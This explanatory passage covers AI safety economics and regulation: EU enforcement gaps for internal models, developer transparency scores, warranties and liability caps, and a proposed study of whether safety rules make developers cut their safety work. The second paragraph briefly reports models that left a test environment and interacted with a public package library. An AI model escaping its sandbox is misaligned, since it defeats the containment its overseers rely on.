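Even if the Act applies, some of the Commission's strongest powers don't fit these cases. It can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, but an internal model isn't on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can also say it has shut the model down and moved to another. He suggested that regulators check whether companies are keeping their Code of Practice commitments and clarify what precautions they could require, such as limits on internet access until a problem is fixed.

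Incident reporting has been uneven too. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that both companies told the Commission about the incidents they disclosed in July before the public learned of them. But according to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about an earlier incident in May, in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

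### What buyers know and pay for

In both economic models, the application company knows exactly how much safety work the developer has done. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they made 100 kinds of information public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The two averages aren't strictly comparable because the 2025 index used different criteria and added companies that disclose little, but some companies had also stopped publishing information that they used to share.

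AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. A company that modifies a model needs this figure to apply the EU's one-third test for whether it has become the model's provider.

Developers usually published test results but often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without being able to handle new ones, so a medical software company would learn more from testing the model on its own unpublished consultations than from the developer's score.

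The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses and averaged 78, which fits the idea that business buyers reward openness. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models many application companies use, were in a middle group that averaged 36, so customers evidently buy without much public information. Large customers may receive more information privately. The index also predates the state laws and the EU's enforcement powers, which may have changed what companies publish.

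A customer's ignorance can make the final product less safe. In the worked example from Tsoy's model, the developer supplies useful data worth 4 and each application company adds 6, for a total of 10. If buyers notice only half the value of the developer's safety work, their fees reflect only that half, and the developer supplies 2. If the application companies discover this in their own tests, they add 8 and the total is still 10. If they assume that the developer supplied the usual 4, they add 6, the total is only 8, and accidents become 25% more common.

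Richards and colleagues describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the tool to their own practice. This shifted responsibility to the hospital, which had bought the tool partly because of the accuracy the developer claimed.

*Whether harm costs the seller.* The filings that Allmendinger and colleagues studied show which harms companies expect to pay for. They mentioned the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures, such as inaccurate answers and security faults, and for 2% of harms spread across society, such as disinformation. This fits the two-company game, but a warning to investors isn't a safety measure, and the study did not cover what companies spent.

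Some companies acted after a costly incident. Cruise, a self-driving car company, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

### What a warranty would reveal

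Contracts could give buyers the information that public reports leave out. In a warranty, a developer promises a certain level of performance and pays if the model falls short. A buyer who can't see how careful a developer was could learn something about that from the warranty the developer is willing to offer.

In the example, a wrong drug name causes 100 units of harm. The software company takes care in every case below. If the developer also takes care, at a cost of 7, the chance of harm is 10%. Otherwise it is 20%.

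| Developer's promise | Cost to a careful developer | Cost to a careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the whole loss | 17 | 20 |
| Pays at most 12 | 8.2 | 2.4 |

If the developer promises to pay the whole loss, being careful is cheaper, so a careful developer can offer the warranty at a lower price. With a cap of 12, which might represent a year's fees, a careless developer can charge less. A buyer who chose the cheapest capped warranty would probably get the careless developer. In this example, the cap would have to be above 70 for being careful to save the developer money.

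A buyer therefore needs to read the liability cap before relying on a warranty. It also needs a test that both sides accept, because the developer may blame an error on how the software company used the model. That argument would often be reasonable, since many failures in the fault reports begin in retrieval or in connections between components. A contract that required both companies to record the model's inputs and outputs would help settle such disputes.

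### How to measure a cutback

Neither Laufer and colleagues nor Tsoy measured whether a real developer cut its safety work because a rule applied to its customers. They prove what companies would do under stated assumptions, and the incident studies count harms but contain no data on safety budgets. This backfiring is therefore a prediction, and citing it as an observed effect of regulation overstates the evidence.

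Measuring a rule's effect on safety work would require knowing how much of that work each company did before and after the rule. Such comparisons are possible in other industries. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to report their safety records to investors. AI incident databases are a poor substitute for injury counts, because a new law may lead journalists and companies to report more incidents even if harm is falling.

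Europe's timetable offers a better opportunity. High-risk rules for uses such as hiring start in December 2027, and those for medical devices start in August 2028. For eight months, application companies in one field will have duties that those in the other don't yet have. Researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Before December 2027, write private sets of hiring tasks and medical tasks, and keep them secret so that developers can't train on them.
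2. Test each new general-purpose model on both sets, without any application company's improvements.
3. Compare how quickly errors fall on each set before and after the hiring rules begin.
4. Ask application companies in both fields how much testing they do, to see whether they are making up for a cutback.

Suppose that models released in the eight months before December 2027 make 15% fewer errors than their predecessors on both the medical and the hiring tasks. In the next eight months, errors fall by 15% on the medical tasks but by only 5% on the hiring tasks. The 10-percentage-point gap would be the estimated effect of the hiring rules on developers. If hiring companies also increased their own testing, that would be good evidence that they were doing work developers had dropped.

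The comparison has several weaknesses. Only a few companies release leading models, so one unusual release could distort the result. Developers know the dates and may adjust early. Much of their work improves hiring and medical answers together, which would hide part of any cutback. Products already on sale can avoid the new rules until their design changes significantly, so the effect may build slowly. Finding no effect would therefore not rule out backfiring, particularly if the floor were far below or above current practice.

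Comparing Europe with another region wouldn't solve these problems, because developers usually sell the same model everywhere. A cutback caused by a European rule would also affect American hospitals.

A laboratory experiment with paid participants would give a cleaner test of the reasoning, though not of real companies. Pairs of participants would play the developer and the application company in the two-company game, with an even revenue share and each unit of profit worth $40. The game makes these predictions:

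| Rule | Developer supplies | Product's safety | Developer earns | Application company earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| Downstream floor of 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | $8.00 | $1.60 |
| Downstream floor of 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | $9.00 | $0.90 |
| Upstream floor of 0.25 and downstream floor of 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |

The table also shows why real people might not behave as the game predicts. With a floor of 0.40, the developer gains only 50 cents by leaving all the work to its partner, and some participants would probably think that too little to justify the unfairness. A floor of 0.45 makes the cutback more tempting, but it leaves the partner with 90 cents, and the partner might withdraw out of anger, leaving both with nothing. In bargaining experiments, people often reject offers they find insulting. If participants did the same here, weak floors would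 backfire less often than the game predicts.

The experiment could also test the main disagreement between the two economic models. Half the pairs would fix the revenue share before the developer chose its safety work, and the other half would negotiate a fee afterwards. If weak floors led to cutbacks only in the first group, regulators would have reason to check how a market sets its fees before setting a floor.
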